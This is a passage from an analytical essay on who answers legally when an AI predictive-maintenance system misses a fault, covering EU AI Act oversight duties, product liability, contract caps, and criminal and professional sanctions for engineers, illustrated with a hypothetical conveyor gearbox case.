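The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of the deployer, which in the gearbox example is the employer. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and the necessary support. They must also follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. Before using the system at work, they must inform the affected workers and their representatives.

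Article 26 requires competence and authority, which are also part of the definition of independent judgement, but it does not explicitly require time. An employer could arguably comply by appointing a well-trained engineer with full authority and far too many recommendations to read, although "necessary support" could sensibly be read to include enough time to do the job. Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. In B's case, the logs might contain only the recommendation and his click, and the employer could have deleted them before a claim for the injury arrives.

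### When would a maintenance system be high-risk?

A maintenance system can be high-risk because of the infrastructure it protects or the product it belongs to. Annex III of the Act covers AI that its supplier intends as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A system that looks for dangerous faults in a gas compressor might therefore qualify. A system can also qualify if it is a product that certain EU laws regulate, or a safety component of one, and the product requires a conformity assessment by an independent body.

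Detecting the need for maintenance can be a safety function. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the example of AI that detects wear in parts whose failure could hurt someone. The draft also counts false negatives, such as missed faults, as malfunctions.

The Commission published that draft in May, before *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July. The amendments exclude AI used only for non-safety purposes such as performance optimisation, but still include any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. A supplier that advertises only "less downtime" may therefore still have a high-risk system if a missed fault could injure someone. For Annex III systems, the Commission adds that a supplier cannot avoid the high-risk category simply by requiring a person to be involved.

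The conveyor is machinery, and under the July amendments Articles 14 and 26 no longer apply directly to high-risk AI in machinery. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation. Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that a manufacturer should in principle no longer need separate assessments under the two laws.

The amending regulation lists the parts of the AI Act that the Commission must carry over. The list includes the section containing Article 14, so the supplier of a high-risk conveyor system will have to design it for human oversight. The list omits Article 26, which requires the employer to appoint competent people with authority, so ordinary workplace safety law will have to cover that duty. The conveyor's monitoring system may not be high-risk, because an ordinary conveyor does not need an independent assessment, although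 some machine-learning safety components do. Passenger lifts are a clearer example, because Articles 14 and 26 still apply to them directly.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems under Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. A supplier that has lawfully put one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date can generally keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, unless the design changes significantly. The delay is partly due to a shortage of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the expected standards had appeared.

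### What an engineer needs in order to judge

An employer that wants its engineers to use their judgement has to give them time. Suppose reading an oil report takes two minutes, and walking to a gearbox and listening to it takes five. Doing both for 60 recommendations would take seven hours of an eight-hour shift. If only 15 of the machines have people working beside them, checking those would take an hour and three quarters.

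The engineer also needs the data behind the recommendation, in a form he can use. For the gearbox, that means this month's spectrum beside last month's, with the oil report on the same screen. The S-92A engineer had access to the reading that would have revealed the failing bearing, but he could not find it on the graph.

Authority to stop the conveyor is of little use to an engineer who expects trouble for using it. Most of the gearboxes that he inspects because of grinding, after the system has cleared them, will turn out to be sound. A manager who treats each of those inspections as a mistake will soon discourage engineers from ordering them, even though they save money overall.

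An unsure engineer needs someone to ask. The S-92A engineer's procedure required him to report alerts but not graphs he could not explain, so an escalation route should cover doubts as well as alarms. The route also needs enough staff, because calls to a one-person desk, like the one in the East Palestine case, may go unanswered.

### A threshold changed by email

Engineers also need to know when someone changes an alarm threshold, and under what conditions the new one applies. In Naser's third thought experiment, two identical office buildings have sensors that produce a daily index of the risk that a column will punch through the floor slab. Above 0.85, everyone must leave. Between 0.65 and 0.85, staff must consult the structural engineer if a special condition also applies, such as heavy equipment or an event with more than 300 people. After six months, weekend furniture moves keep pushing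 the index to between 0.66 and 0.68, and staff complain about false alarms.

In one building, the engineer analyses three months of data and finds that these spikes fade within hours. He raises the consultation threshold to 0.70 for rises that last a day or less, but keeps it at 0.65 for longer ones and leaves the rule on special conditions unchanged. He records the change and his reasons in the building's monitoring charter and commits to quarterly reviews for a year. The owner acknowledges the remaining risk.

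In the other building, the engineer simply emails that the consultation threshold is now 0.70 and the evacuation threshold is still 0.85. Staff take this to mean they don't need to act below 0.70.

Four months later, a technology conference brings heavy displays into a corner of the building, and the index rises to 0.68. If the engineer revised the charter, staff recognise a special condition and call him. He checks the live data, recommends spreading the load and schedules an inspection for the next morning. If he sent the email, staff see 0.68 and do nothing. The displays are gone after eight hours, and by morning the index is back to normal.

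Neither building is damaged, so the experiment shows the loss of a safeguard rather than an accident. The staff who did nothing followed the only rule they had. If someone had been hurt, the engineer who left out the conditions and the organisation that let him change a safety rule casually would have had more to answer for.

Naser blames the lack of documentation, since the new threshold may have been technically sound. But even in the building with the revised charter, the new threshold alone would not have required a call for a reading of 0.68 for eight hours. The rule on special conditions did. One more sentence in the email stating that rule might have been enough. A carefully revised charter would have failed in the same way as the email if the staff on duty had never read it.

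A badly chosen threshold can do much more damage without making any engineer's decision unreasonable. Suppose that the employer raises the gearbox system's threshold to reduce false alarms. The share of sound gearboxes it flags falls from 5% to 1%, but the share of failing ones it catches falls from 90% to 70%. For 10,000 gearboxes, the change has these effects:

| | Old threshold | New threshold |
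|---|---|---|
| Gearboxes flagged and inspected | 670 | 238 |
| Cost of inspections | £3.35 million | £1.19 million |
| Failures among cleared gearboxes | 20 | 60 |
| Cost of those failures | £8 million | £24 million |

The employer loses nearly £14 million overall, and three times as many cleared gearboxes fail, but each cleared gearbox still has only about a 0.6% chance of failing. The expected loss from accepting an all-clear is about £2,460, less than the £5,000 cost of an inspection. An engineer with no other evidence is therefore right not to order an inspection, and an audit of individual decisions would find nothing wrong. It is the employer's job to discover the mistake by comparing failures across the plant before and after the change.

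### The cost of reviewing everything

An employer might respond to these risks by making engineers review and document every recommendation. Clyde & Co similarly suggests that clinicians who use AI chatbots should record why they used the tool, what they asked it, how they applied the answer to the patient and why they agreed with it. If an engineer took three minutes to write such a note for each of 60 recommendations, he would spend three hours of his shift on notes, mostly about machines that were sound or endangered nobody, and would have less time to listen to the gearboxes.

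Compulsory review may also add hardly any safety. Nearly every all-clear is right, so an engineer who has to review them all may soon start signing them off without looking. A rule that nobody has time to follow could even hurt the employer's defence, because the worker's lawyer could use the rule to show what the employer thought necessary and the rota to show that engineers had no time to do it.

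These are good reasons to limit compulsory review, but not to abandon it. If engineers looked only at alarms, nobody would catch a fault that the system missed. The employer could require a brief check of all-clears for machines that people work beside, and review a random sample of the rest. The check should use evidence that the system lacks, such as the oil report.

The employer can also test the reviews by occasionally giving reviewers old records from gearboxes that later failed, clearly separated from any live machine's controls. If reviewers pass most of these records as healthy, the reviews are achieving little, and the money would be better spent on guards.

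## What does the supplier answer for?

The supplier may face claims from both the employer and the injured worker. The employer's claim depends mainly on the contract, which often leaves the employer with most of the loss. The worker has no contract with the supplier and so has to rely on negligence or product liability.

### What the contract leaves with the employer

*AI Predictive Maintenance in the Manufacturing and Supply Chains*, a guide for car-parts makers by the US law firm Foley, describes a typical dispute. A parts maker buys a predictive-maintenance system after the supplier promises "95% accuracy" in a sales presentation. Six months later, the system fails to flag a worn bearing in a welding robot. The bearing seizes, the line stops and deliveries run 36 hours late. The parts maker has to pay penalties to the car manufacturer, as well as the cost of express freight. Contracts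 for such systems often do not guarantee performance in the plant or specify who is responsible for data quality, and they often cap the supplier's liability at the subscription fee.

A promise of 95% accuracy is worth very little, even in a contract. The invented gearbox system is right about 94.9% of the time, but a system that cleared every gearbox without checking it would be right 98% of the time, because only 2% are about to fail. Foley advises buyers to ask for two figures: how often an alert is correct (27% for the gearbox system) and what share of failures the system catches (90%). But one missed fault does not break a promise to catch 90% of faults. A plant with ten such gearboxes would average only two or three failures a year, too few to show that the system catches less than 90%. A fixed payment for each missed fault would be easier to enforce.

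Suppose the employer pays £30,000 a year to monitor those ten gearboxes. One that the system has cleared breaks, at an extra cost of £400,000, made up of £60,000 for repairs and £340,000 in lost production and customers' penalties. The contract caps the supplier's liability at one year's fee. It also excludes "consequential" loss, as Foley says nearly every software contract does. If the supplier is in breach and the exclusion covers everything except the repairs, the result depends on both terms:

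| Contract terms | Supplier pays | Employer bears |
|---|---|---|
| £30,000 cap, consequential loss excluded | £30,000 | £370,000 |
| £30,000 cap, no exclusion | £30,000 | £370,000 |
| £500,000 cap, consequential loss excluded | £60,000 | £340,000 |
| £500,000 cap, no exclusion | £400,000 | £0 |

An employer that negotiates only one of the two terms therefore gains little or nothing. In England the exclusion may matter less, because courts have traditionally read "consequential loss" narrowly. The exclusion may not cover production that a plant would ordinarily lose in a breakdown, unless the clause also mentions lost profits.

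The supplier has a reasonable argument for the cap. On the earlier figures, missed faults cost an average of £9,600 a year per gearbox, or £96,000 for ten. If the supplier had to cover that whole cost, it would have to more than quadruple its fee. The employer could afford the higher fee, since the system saves it about £460,000 a year compared with inspecting every gearbox every month. But the employer would then be buying insurance from a software company, and an insurer might offer the same cover for less.

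Many suppliers also include an "advisory only" clause, which describes the system's output as advice and leaves every maintenance decision to the customer. This clause makes it harder to argue that the supplier promised a reliable machine, and easier for the supplier to blame the engineer's decision. It does not obviously excuse a supplier that promised a particular detection rate and failed to achieve it.

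Suppliers often blame the customer's sensors too. Foley recommends that the contract set standards for the data, require notice when the data don't meet them, and allow time to correct the data. If an accelerometer sticks at a healthy reading, the contract should specify whether the plant or the supplier's software was supposed to detect the fault.

None of these terms limits what the injured worker can claim. In England, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 also prevents a business from excluding liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and requires many other exclusions in standard terms to be reasonable. The employer may still end up paying if it agreed in the contract to reimburse the supplier for injury claims.

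### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), Directive 2024/2853, replaces the EU's 1985 product liability directive. The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*, gives the original date of 9 December, which a correction later moved by one day.

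A monitoring system already on the market normally stays under the old rules. But the new Directive treats a substantially modified product as a new one, even if the change comes from a software update or from the system's own continuous learning. A major retraining of the model could therefore bring an older system under the new rules.

Member states have to pass laws implementing the Directive by 9 December, and several will be late. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith counted three that had finished: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), a blog for small businesses, reports that Germany published its law on 27 October and that Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December. In a country that misses the deadline, a worker cannot sue a private supplier under the Directive itself and has to rely on existing national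 law, which the courts must interpret in line with the Directive as far as they can. CMS's *Transposition Time Updates* notes that Northern Ireland must also implement the Directive, so the UK will have two sets of rules.

### Is a wrong recommendation a defective product?

The new Directive expressly covers software, whether it runs on the plant's computers or the supplier provides it by online subscription. It does not cover information or services as such. Under the old rules, the CJEU held in *Krone-Verlag* (2021) that incorrect advice in a newspaper's health column did not make the newspaper a defective product. The column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes.

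The better view is that the software is the product, and that a wrong estimate, such as "this gearbox can run for another 30 days", is evidence of a defect in how it works. A supplier might object that the estimate is only information. But under the Directive, courts should consider whether a product designed to prevent damage, such as a smoke alarm, has failed to do so, and an alarm that stays silent also only gives its owner wrong information. The argument for a defect would be much weaker if a consultant studied the vibration data and emailed the same estimate, because that would be a service.

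A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. One missed fault does not prove a defect, since nobody can expect a monitoring system to catch everything. The worker would have a better case if the supplier had advertised a 90% detection rate after testing only on bearings from the training data, and the system caught far fewer faults on new bearings.

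The "advisory only" label will not help the supplier much, because the preamble to the Directive says warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Courts must also consider foreseeable use, including mistakes a machine's user makes through lack of concentration. A supplier can easily foresee that an engineer with 60 recommendations to clear will accept some without checking them.

The employer may itself count as a manufacturer. The Directive's definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, so an employer that built its own monitoring system could well be liable. Januschewsky thinks a business does not become a manufacturer just by using AI internally. That is right for a system it has bought, but an employer that substantially modified a supplier's model without the supplier's involvement could well be liable too.

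### What the worker has to prove

The worker must prove that the product was defective, that he suffered damage and that the defect caused it. He may know nothing about the software, so if he presents enough evidence to make his claim plausible, the Directive requires the court to order the supplier to disclose relevant evidence, within the limits of what is necessary and proportionate. That could include the supplier's test results for gearboxes outside the training data, which the court can require the supplier to present in an understandable form. If the worker sues only the supplier, he needs national rules to obtain the employer's access logs, because the Directive does not regulate disclosure by third parties.

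The court must presume a defect if the supplier fails to disclose what it should, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, or if the product obviously malfunctioned. Once there is a defect, the court must presume that it caused the harm if such a defect typically causes that kind of harm.

A further presumption applies if the worker would face excessive difficulty in proving the defect or causation, for example because the case is technically complex. He then has to show only that the defect or the causal link is likely. According to the preamble, machine learning is one source of such complexity, and a claimant need not explain how an AI system works. The supplier can rebut any of these presumptions.

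The Directive covers the worker's injury but none of the employer's losses. It compensates only natural persons and excludes both purely financial loss and property used exclusively for professional purposes. The employer therefore has to recover the cost of the gearbox and the lost production under its contract, subject to the cap. No contract can limit the supplier's liability to the worker under the Directive. An insurer that has compensated him may be able to take over his claim.

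Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October for new AI liability rules to replace the proposal that the Commission withdrew in 2025, but Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that the AI Act is enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

### England and the United States

The main English statute, the Consumer Protection Act 1987, implemented the old directive and defines a product as "goods or electricity". *The Law and Economics of AI Liability* (Buiten, de Streel and Peitz, 2022) reports that lawyers have read the old directive's equivalent term, "movables", as tangible goods. A vibration sensor with faulty built-in software is therefore probably a product in England, but software that the plant uses online may not be. The worker has to prove that the supplier was negligent if the software is not a product,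 or if the supplier's analysts gave the advice as a service.

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law. An influential 1998 summary by the American Law Institute defines products mainly as tangible property and excludes services, but courts have made exceptions. In *Aetna v Jeppesen* (1981), a federal appeal court treated a misleading navigation chart as a defective product after an airliner crashed near Las Vegas. In *Winter v G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the same court refused to treat a mushroom guide as a product after readers picked and ate poisonous mushrooms. It explained that a chart is a technical tool, like a compass, and suggested that software that fails to produce the intended result might also be a product.

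A gearbox monitor is much more like the chart than the mushroom guide, because its user wants a reading to act on. The court treated the chart as a product even though its users were also trained professionals.

### Does the engineer's decision break the chain?

The supplier's best argument is that a trained professional was there to check the recommendation. It sold the tool to be used by engineers, who, unlike the software, can hear the gearbox and read the oil report. Engineer B had the last chance to prevent the accident, and if the supplier has to pay anyway, his employer has less reason to make him check.

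The worker can reply that employers buy the system so that engineers do not have to inspect every machine. In the gearbox example, nearly all the savings depend on engineers leaving cleared gearboxes alone. The supplier cannot sensibly advertise those savings and then treat reliance on an all-clear as unexpected. And if the engineer could not have noticed the error from outside, for example because the gearbox made no noise and its oil was normal, the engineer's presence was no safeguard.

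English negligence law has dealt with similar arguments for decades. *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932) made manufacturers liable to consumers who had no reasonable chance to examine the product first. Later courts have generally asked whether the manufacturer could reasonably expect someone to examine the product and find the danger. In *Taylor v Rover* (1966), a badly hardened chisel injured a worker, but its manufacturer was not liable because the employer already knew it was dangerous and had kept it in use.

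*Clay v Crump* (1964) is closer to B's case. A demolition contractor told an architect that a wall was safe to leave standing, and the architect accepted this without examining the wall. It fell, killing two workmen and injuring another, the claimant. The court held the contractor, the architect and the builders all liable. The architect bore the largest share, 42%, despite having relied on the contractor's advice, and his failure to check the wall did not excuse the contractor.

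On this reasoning, B's click would not normally protect a negligent supplier. The supplier would have a much better defence if an engineer heard loud grinding, realised the all-clear was wrong and kept the conveyor running anyway. Engineer A's careful agreement would not provide that defence, because his checks revealed nothing wrong and he still relied on the system for the 30 days.

The new Directive is stricter with suppliers. If a defect and a third party's act or omission both caused the harm, the supplier's liability to the injured person stays the same, although national law may let the supplier claim a contribution from the third party. A court can reduce the damages if the injured person was at fault. B's failure to check would therefore not reduce the worker's damages, but it might reduce B's own if he were the one injured.

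B's deference may even help the worker prove causation against the supplier. The court asks what would have happened if the system had correctly raised an alarm, and an engineer who always follows the system's recommendations would have inspected the gearbox. The supplier would have a better argument at a plant where engineers often keep machines in service despite an alarm, as Harris and Yellen's technicians did with trucks. However, sending out a truck that may break down is less dangerous than running a conveyor beside people.

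The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. As Pinsent Masons quotes it, liability for what AI does autonomously is "highly likely" to fall on "a developer and/or deployer", unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. This is of limited help to the worker, because the gearbox system only makes recommendations and the deployer is his employer. The taskforce also considers how much supervision someone *should* have exercised, so the supplier can point to B again. The supplier's position would be much weaker if its software kept the conveyor running without human approval.

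The supplier's liability also depends on the system's purpose. According to *AI liability clarified?*, the taskforce does not expect developers of general-purpose models to be liable in most cases for unforeseeable downstream harm. A company that sells software specifically to predict gearbox failures would struggle to argue that a missed gearbox failure was unforeseeable. If B had asked a general chatbot about the vibration data instead, the chatbot's developer would have a better defence.

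### Who should pay, according to an economic model

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) uses a mathematical model to compare ways of dividing liability between an AI firm and an expert user. The expert can take a safe action or a risky one that earns her more. Conditions are bad with probability *q*, and the risky action then causes harm *H* to someone else and damages her reputation.

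The AI advises her on whether conditions are good. With probability ρ its output is reliable and therefore correct, and otherwise it is no better than a coin toss. She can pay to check the output, which exposes an unreliable one with probability *m*. The firm can spend money to increase ρ, but buyers cannot see whether it has done so.

If the expert has to pay for the harm, she checks whenever checking is worthwhile. But the firm does not invest in accuracy, because buyers will not pay more for an improvement they cannot see. If the firm has to pay, it invests in accuracy, but the expert's incentives are distorted. She may take too many risks at someone else's expense or, if very worried about her reputation, too few.

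De Chiara and colleagues find that making the user liable can be better overall only if it leads the user to do worthwhile checks, which requires a system of moderate accuracy. Once the system is so accurate that checking is no longer worthwhile, the firm should be liable.

The model also predicts that good human checking can make the AI worse. When the firm is liable, a small increase in ρ reduces its expected liability at the rate of

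(1 − m) × qH / 2.

With the gearbox figures of *q* = 2% and *H* = £400,000, raising ρ by one percentage point saves the firm £40 per recommendation if nobody checks. If the engineer's check catches 60% of unreliable outputs, the saving is only £16, so the firm has less reason to improve the system.

De Chiara and colleagues consider two compromises: splitting the cost of the harm, and making the firm pay only if the user checked. If the cost is split, a larger share for the user encourages checking and a larger share for the firm encourages investment, so the best split depends on which matters more. Under the second rule, the supplier would pay in A's case and the employer in B's. But the court would have to know who had checked, and a page of copied reasons like Engineer C's could make the supplier pay. The rule also fails once the system is accurate enough that users stop checking, because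 the firm then pays nothing and stops investing.

These results depend on assumptions that only partly fit a plant. The model assumes that the person who checks also pays for the harm if the user is liable, but in a plant the engineer checks and the employer usually pays. Making the employer liable therefore improves checking only if the employer gives the engineer enough time for it. The model's check also shows only whether the AI's output is reliable, much like testing for a stuck sensor. This leaves out one of the main benefits of independent judgement, which is new evidence about the machine itself, such as an oil report on a gearbox.

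The case for making the firm liable depends on the assumption that buyers cannot see how accurate a system is. This seems realistic, because published tests can badly overstate performance on new bearings. In the model, if buyers could observe accuracy, making the user liable would produce both the right amount of checking and the right investment. Independent tests on machines outside the training data could therefore achieve some of what liability rules are meant to achieve.

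### Will insurance cover it?

A right to damages is worth little if a small supplier cannot pay, so Foley recommends that the contract require the supplier to carry insurance. But the policy may not clearly cover the accident. Claims Journal's *When AI Leaves the Screen, the Stakes Change* (2026), an opinion piece, warns that cyber insurance and general liability insurance can both fail to cover the loss when a faulty control system injures someone or damages property.

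Some insurers have also begun to exclude AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. These probably don't apply to a model that only estimates a gearbox's remaining life, but they may apply to a chatbot that turns the estimate into written advice. The US insurer W. R. Berkley had already drafted a broader exclusion, for any use of AI, in professional liability policies. An independent engineer with that exclusion in his policy could be uninsured for a claim like the one against B, even if he had checked the recommendation as carefully as A did.

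## Can the engineer be prosecuted or lose a licence?

An employer or insurer can pay damages for an engineer, but a prison sentence or the loss of a licence falls on the engineer himself. Personal sanctions therefore depend more than compensation does on what he knew and how badly he behaved. An injured worker needs the same money whether the engineer was slightly careless or reckless, and English negligence law awards it in both cases. A prosecutor usually has to show something much worse than ordinary carelessness, while a professional body considers whether the engineer is fit to keep practising.

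### Gross negligence manslaughter

The most serious charge an engineer is likely to face in England is gross negligence manslaughter. It requires a death, so suppose that the worker beside the conveyor died. Henderson Chambers' *R v Hawkins, Dixon, MPM North West Ltd* (2021) cites *R v Broughton* (2020), in which the Court of Appeal set out six things the prosecution must prove:

1. The defendant owed the victim a duty of care.
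2. He negligently breached that duty.
3. There was a serious and obvious risk of death at the time.
4. It was reasonably foreseeable at the time that the breach gave rise to such a risk.
5. The breach caused the death or contributed significantly to it.
6. The breach was so exceptionally bad that it deserved punishment as a crime.

The first two are the same as in a claim for damages, so the prosecution might well prove them against Engineer B. The others are much harder to prove. The CPS's *Gross Negligence Manslaughter*, guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, quotes a judge's direction that even very serious errors of judgement are "nowhere near enough". The jury must also be sure that the breach contributed to the death. Listening to the gearbox might, for example, have caught 12 of the 20 faults the system missed. The worker's family could win damages on that 60% chance, but a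 jury could not be sure from that figure alone that listening would have saved him.

### *R v Rose*

The leading case on a professional who failed to look is the Court of Appeal's *Honey Maria Rose v R* (2017). In February 2012, Honey Rose, an optometrist, tested the eyes of a seven-year-old boy, Vincent Barker, at a shop in Ipswich. A colleague had already photographed the backs of Vincent's eyes. An expert said the images showed a swollen optic nerve and that any competent optometrist would have referred him urgently to hospital. Rose recorded no concerns and set his next appointment for a year later. He died that July from a build-up of fluid in the brain, which surgeons could have treated until the day of his death.

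Optometrists have a statutory duty to examine the inside of the eye. A jury convicted Rose of manslaughter, and the judge gave her a two-year suspended sentence. The image software had not recorded when anyone opened the pictures, so investigators had no access log like the one at the conveyor plant.

The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction. It held that a court must judge the risk from what was known at the time of the breach, and cannot add what the defendant would have learned by doing her job properly. The boy had no symptoms that pointed to an obvious risk of death, and the mere possibility that a test would reveal something fatal was not enough.

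The barristers' chambers 2 Hare Court (2017) notes that the law of manslaughter is the same for health and safety cases as for medical ones, so the ruling would help B. When he clicked "accept", he knew that the gearbox had some wear and that the system had predicted it would run for another 30 days. On the invented figures, the gearbox's chance of failing was 0.21%. If one failure in ten killed somebody, the chance of a death was about one in 4,700. A prosecution would almost certainly fail, whatever the oil report would have shown.

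### The engineer who looked

Now suppose the laboratory had written on the oil report that the gears were breaking up and the conveyor should stop at once. A reads the report, wrongly decides the laboratory has mixed up its samples, and accepts the 30-day estimate. B never opens the report. Under *Rose*, the warning counts against A, who read it, but not against B, who would have learned of it only from the check he skipped. A could therefore face a jury, while a judge would probably stop the case against B, even though B did less to protect the worker.

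Mullock (2018), in *Gross Negligence (Medical) Manslaughter and the Puzzling Implications of Negligent Ignorance*, reads *Rose* as requiring a risk that was obvious to the defendant, rather than one that ought to have been. The court reasoned that professionals would otherwise be guilty of manslaughter whenever they skipped a routine test that would have revealed a fatal condition. This is a fair concern, because luck would then decide which of the people who skipped a test became criminals. But a duty to inspect exists to find dangers that nobody can see from outside, and *Rose* makes it very difficult to convict someone of manslaughter for missing them.

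A's position is better than it first appears. He made an error of judgement, even if a serious one, and to convict him the jury would have to find his conduct truly exceptionally bad.

B's protection also has limits, as the Court of Appeal's decision in *Winterton v R* (2018) shows. Andrew Winterton managed a building site where a contractor had dug a trench two metres deep, with vertical sides, in loose ground. A visitor from the water company warned workers that the trench had no supports. The next day it collapsed and killed a labourer, Shane Wilkinson. Winterton said he had never seen the trench open and unsupported, and his lawyers relied on *Rose*. The trial judge had sentenced him to four years in prison, and the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction. Winterton visited the site daily, and the jury could have concluded that he knew about the trench or was wilfully blind to it. The court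 agreed with the prosecution that, unlike Rose, he did not need to do a test to discover the danger.

An engineer who leaves an oil report unread is more like Rose. One who walks past a smoking gearbox, or ignores an operator who tells him it is shaking itself apart, is more like Winterton. Grinding alone might not be enough for a conviction. In the earlier calculation, it raised the chance of failure to 4.1%. If one failure in ten were fatal, the chance of a death would be about one in 240, but the trench in Winterton's case was certain to collapse sooner or later.

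The Law Commission's *Law of homicide* (2026), a consultation that closed in September, provisionally proposes changes to the offence. Juries now have to ask whether the conduct was bad enough to be criminal, which is circular. Under the proposal, they would instead ask whether it was truly exceptionally bad and fell far below what could reasonably be expected. They would still judge what was foreseeable at the time of the breach, so B's advantage over A would probably remain.

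### Health and safety offences

B is more likely to be prosecuted under section 7 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. As the trade magazine SHP explains, it requires employees to take reasonable care for their own safety and that of others whom their work may affect. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. The prosecution does not have to prove that anyone was killed or injured, or that more care would have prevented it. B could be guilty even on the original facts, where the oil and the sidebands were normal and a civil claim against him would fail.

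In the Winterton case, for example, the jury acquitted Dean Wortley, the contractor who dug the trench, of manslaughter but convicted him of health and safety offences, and he received 12 months in prison.

Prosecutors normally look at the employer first. The HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, advises inspectors in *Proceeding against employees* to act against the employer alone if the employer seems mainly to blame. They should consider action against the employee if the employer took all reasonably practicable steps to ensure compliance. They should also ask whether staff followed the official system of work in practice, whether the employee had been warned, and whether his offence created an obvious risk. If everyone at B's plant accepts recommendations in half a minute and the managers know it, the employer is the more likely defendant. B would be at greater risk of prosecution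 if his colleagues read the oil reports and his manager had twice warned him to do the same.

### The decision not to prosecute over G-REDL

Nobody faced trial over the G-REDL helicopter crash, although the operator, Bond, had omitted a mandatory maintenance task. The Crown Office (2013), Scotland's prosecution service, announced on 22 March, before the public inquiry heard its evidence, that there was "insufficient evidence for a prosecution". When the inquiry's findings appeared a year later, the families again called for a criminal case. The Crown Office replied, according to The Herald, that its decision was still correct because a reasonable doubt remained over the technical cause.

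The doubt is a good reason not to bring a homicide charge, because a flaw in the metal would have made the missing task irrelevant. But according to the BBC's *Super Puma crash*, the families' solicitor, Tom Marshall, had wanted prosecutors to consider corporate culpable homicide first and, if that was a "bridge too far", a less serious charge under the Health and Safety at Work Act. That charge would not have required proof of what broke the gear, so the Crown's stated reason does not fully answer him, though prosecutors may have had other reasons. Pyle, who led the inquiry, thought it important that the Lord Advocate should not have to explain such decisions.

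Marshall proposed a homicide charge against the company. Pyle found that the engineers had tried to do their jobs diligently, which would have made a serious charge against them difficult even if the cause had been certain.

### Professional discipline

A professional regulator can act where a criminal court cannot. CMS's *Optometrist cleared of gross negligence manslaughter by the Court of Appeal* reports that Rose's regulator suspended her after she won her appeal. The appeal judges had said they were not condoning her negligence.

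For engineers, the clearest statements about AI come from the United States. *Policy Statement 573* (2024), from the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE), says that civil engineers must keep responsibility for their projects, including operations and maintenance, because AI "cannot be held accountable" and cannot replace their judgement. Hoke (2025), the society's general counsel, links this to the section of its ethics code requiring engineers to consider the capabilities and limitations of new technologies. She warns that overreliance on AI can tempt engineers to work beyond their competence or make careless decisions that endanger people.

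The ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers gives a more detailed example in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. In this hypothetical case, an environmental engineer used AI to draft a report and a set of design documents. He checked the report thoroughly against journal articles but gave the designs only a cursory review, and the client then found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features in them.

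The board accepted that the engineer had kept control of the report, but criticised him for uploading the client's confidential data and leaving out citations. It found his handling of the designs unethical because he had put his professional seal on them without being in "responsible charge", which means taking an active part in the work and making or supervising the engineering decisions. The board thought AI output needs at least as much scrutiny as human work, and compared it to an intern's solution, which the engineer should challenge and understand before accepting.

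The board had taken a similar position before. In 1990, it worried that engineers would use computer-aided design as a "crutch". In 1998, it considered an advertisement for a CD-ROM that promised to let engineers who had never designed a highway do so by clicking on "Highways". It concluded that an engineer who relied on the disc to offer services outside his competence would be acting unethically.

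The NSPE's opinions are advisory, but state licensing boards can take an engineer's licence away. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024) concludes that existing rules cover AI. Under the opinion, licensees should not rely on AI without review and are responsible for anything they sign and seal. Discipline is stricter than negligence law in that an engineer who seals work he did not control can break the rules even if the work turns out to be sound.

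However, the rule on seals fits maintenance badly. An engineer can direct how a drawing develops and check its dimensions, but he has no part in producing a 30-day life estimate. He can control the decision to keep the machine running, so a board should expect him to have reviewed that decision.

### Who has a licence to lose?

These rules don't cover many maintenance engineers. Accepting a recommendation in maintenance software does not normally require a professional seal. Many US states exempt engineers who work on their own employer's plant from licensing, and in the UK anyone may call themselves an engineer and maintain a conveyor. A chartered engineer can lose the title for misconduct but can usually carry on working. Dismissal is probably a greater risk to B than a professional tribunal.

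In aviation, by contrast, engineers must hold the appropriate licence or authorisation to certify an aircraft as fit to return to service after maintenance, as the two who examined the S-92A's vibration graph did. Under the EU's licensing rules, the authorities can suspend or revoke a licence for negligent maintenance, or for releasing an aircraft without verifying that the specified work has been done.

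### Just culture

Engineers who fear for their licences may hide mistakes that others could learn from. Aviation addresses this with "just culture", which *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) defines as a culture that does not punish people for actions or decisions "commensurate with their experience and training", but does not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. The UK's version of the regulation keeps this definition. A European aviation declaration on just culture, available from the European Union Agency for Railways (2022), adds that organisations should not judge individuals by the outcome of an event.

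The Regulation turns part of this principle into legal protection. People who sign an aircraft's release to service must report significant safety problems within 72 hours. Their employer may not then penalise them for what they reported, and nobody may use the report against them in disciplinary proceedings, though national criminal law still applies. These protections do not cover wilful misconduct, or a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility.

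The S-92A engineer told his managers the next day that he had forgotten to mention the strange graph, which is the kind of openness the rules are meant to encourage. But if he had kept quiet and his employer had found the lapse in its own computer logs, the ban on using reports against him would not have protected him. The European Commission has also acknowledged difficulties in applying the just culture provisions.

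### Trained to trust the system

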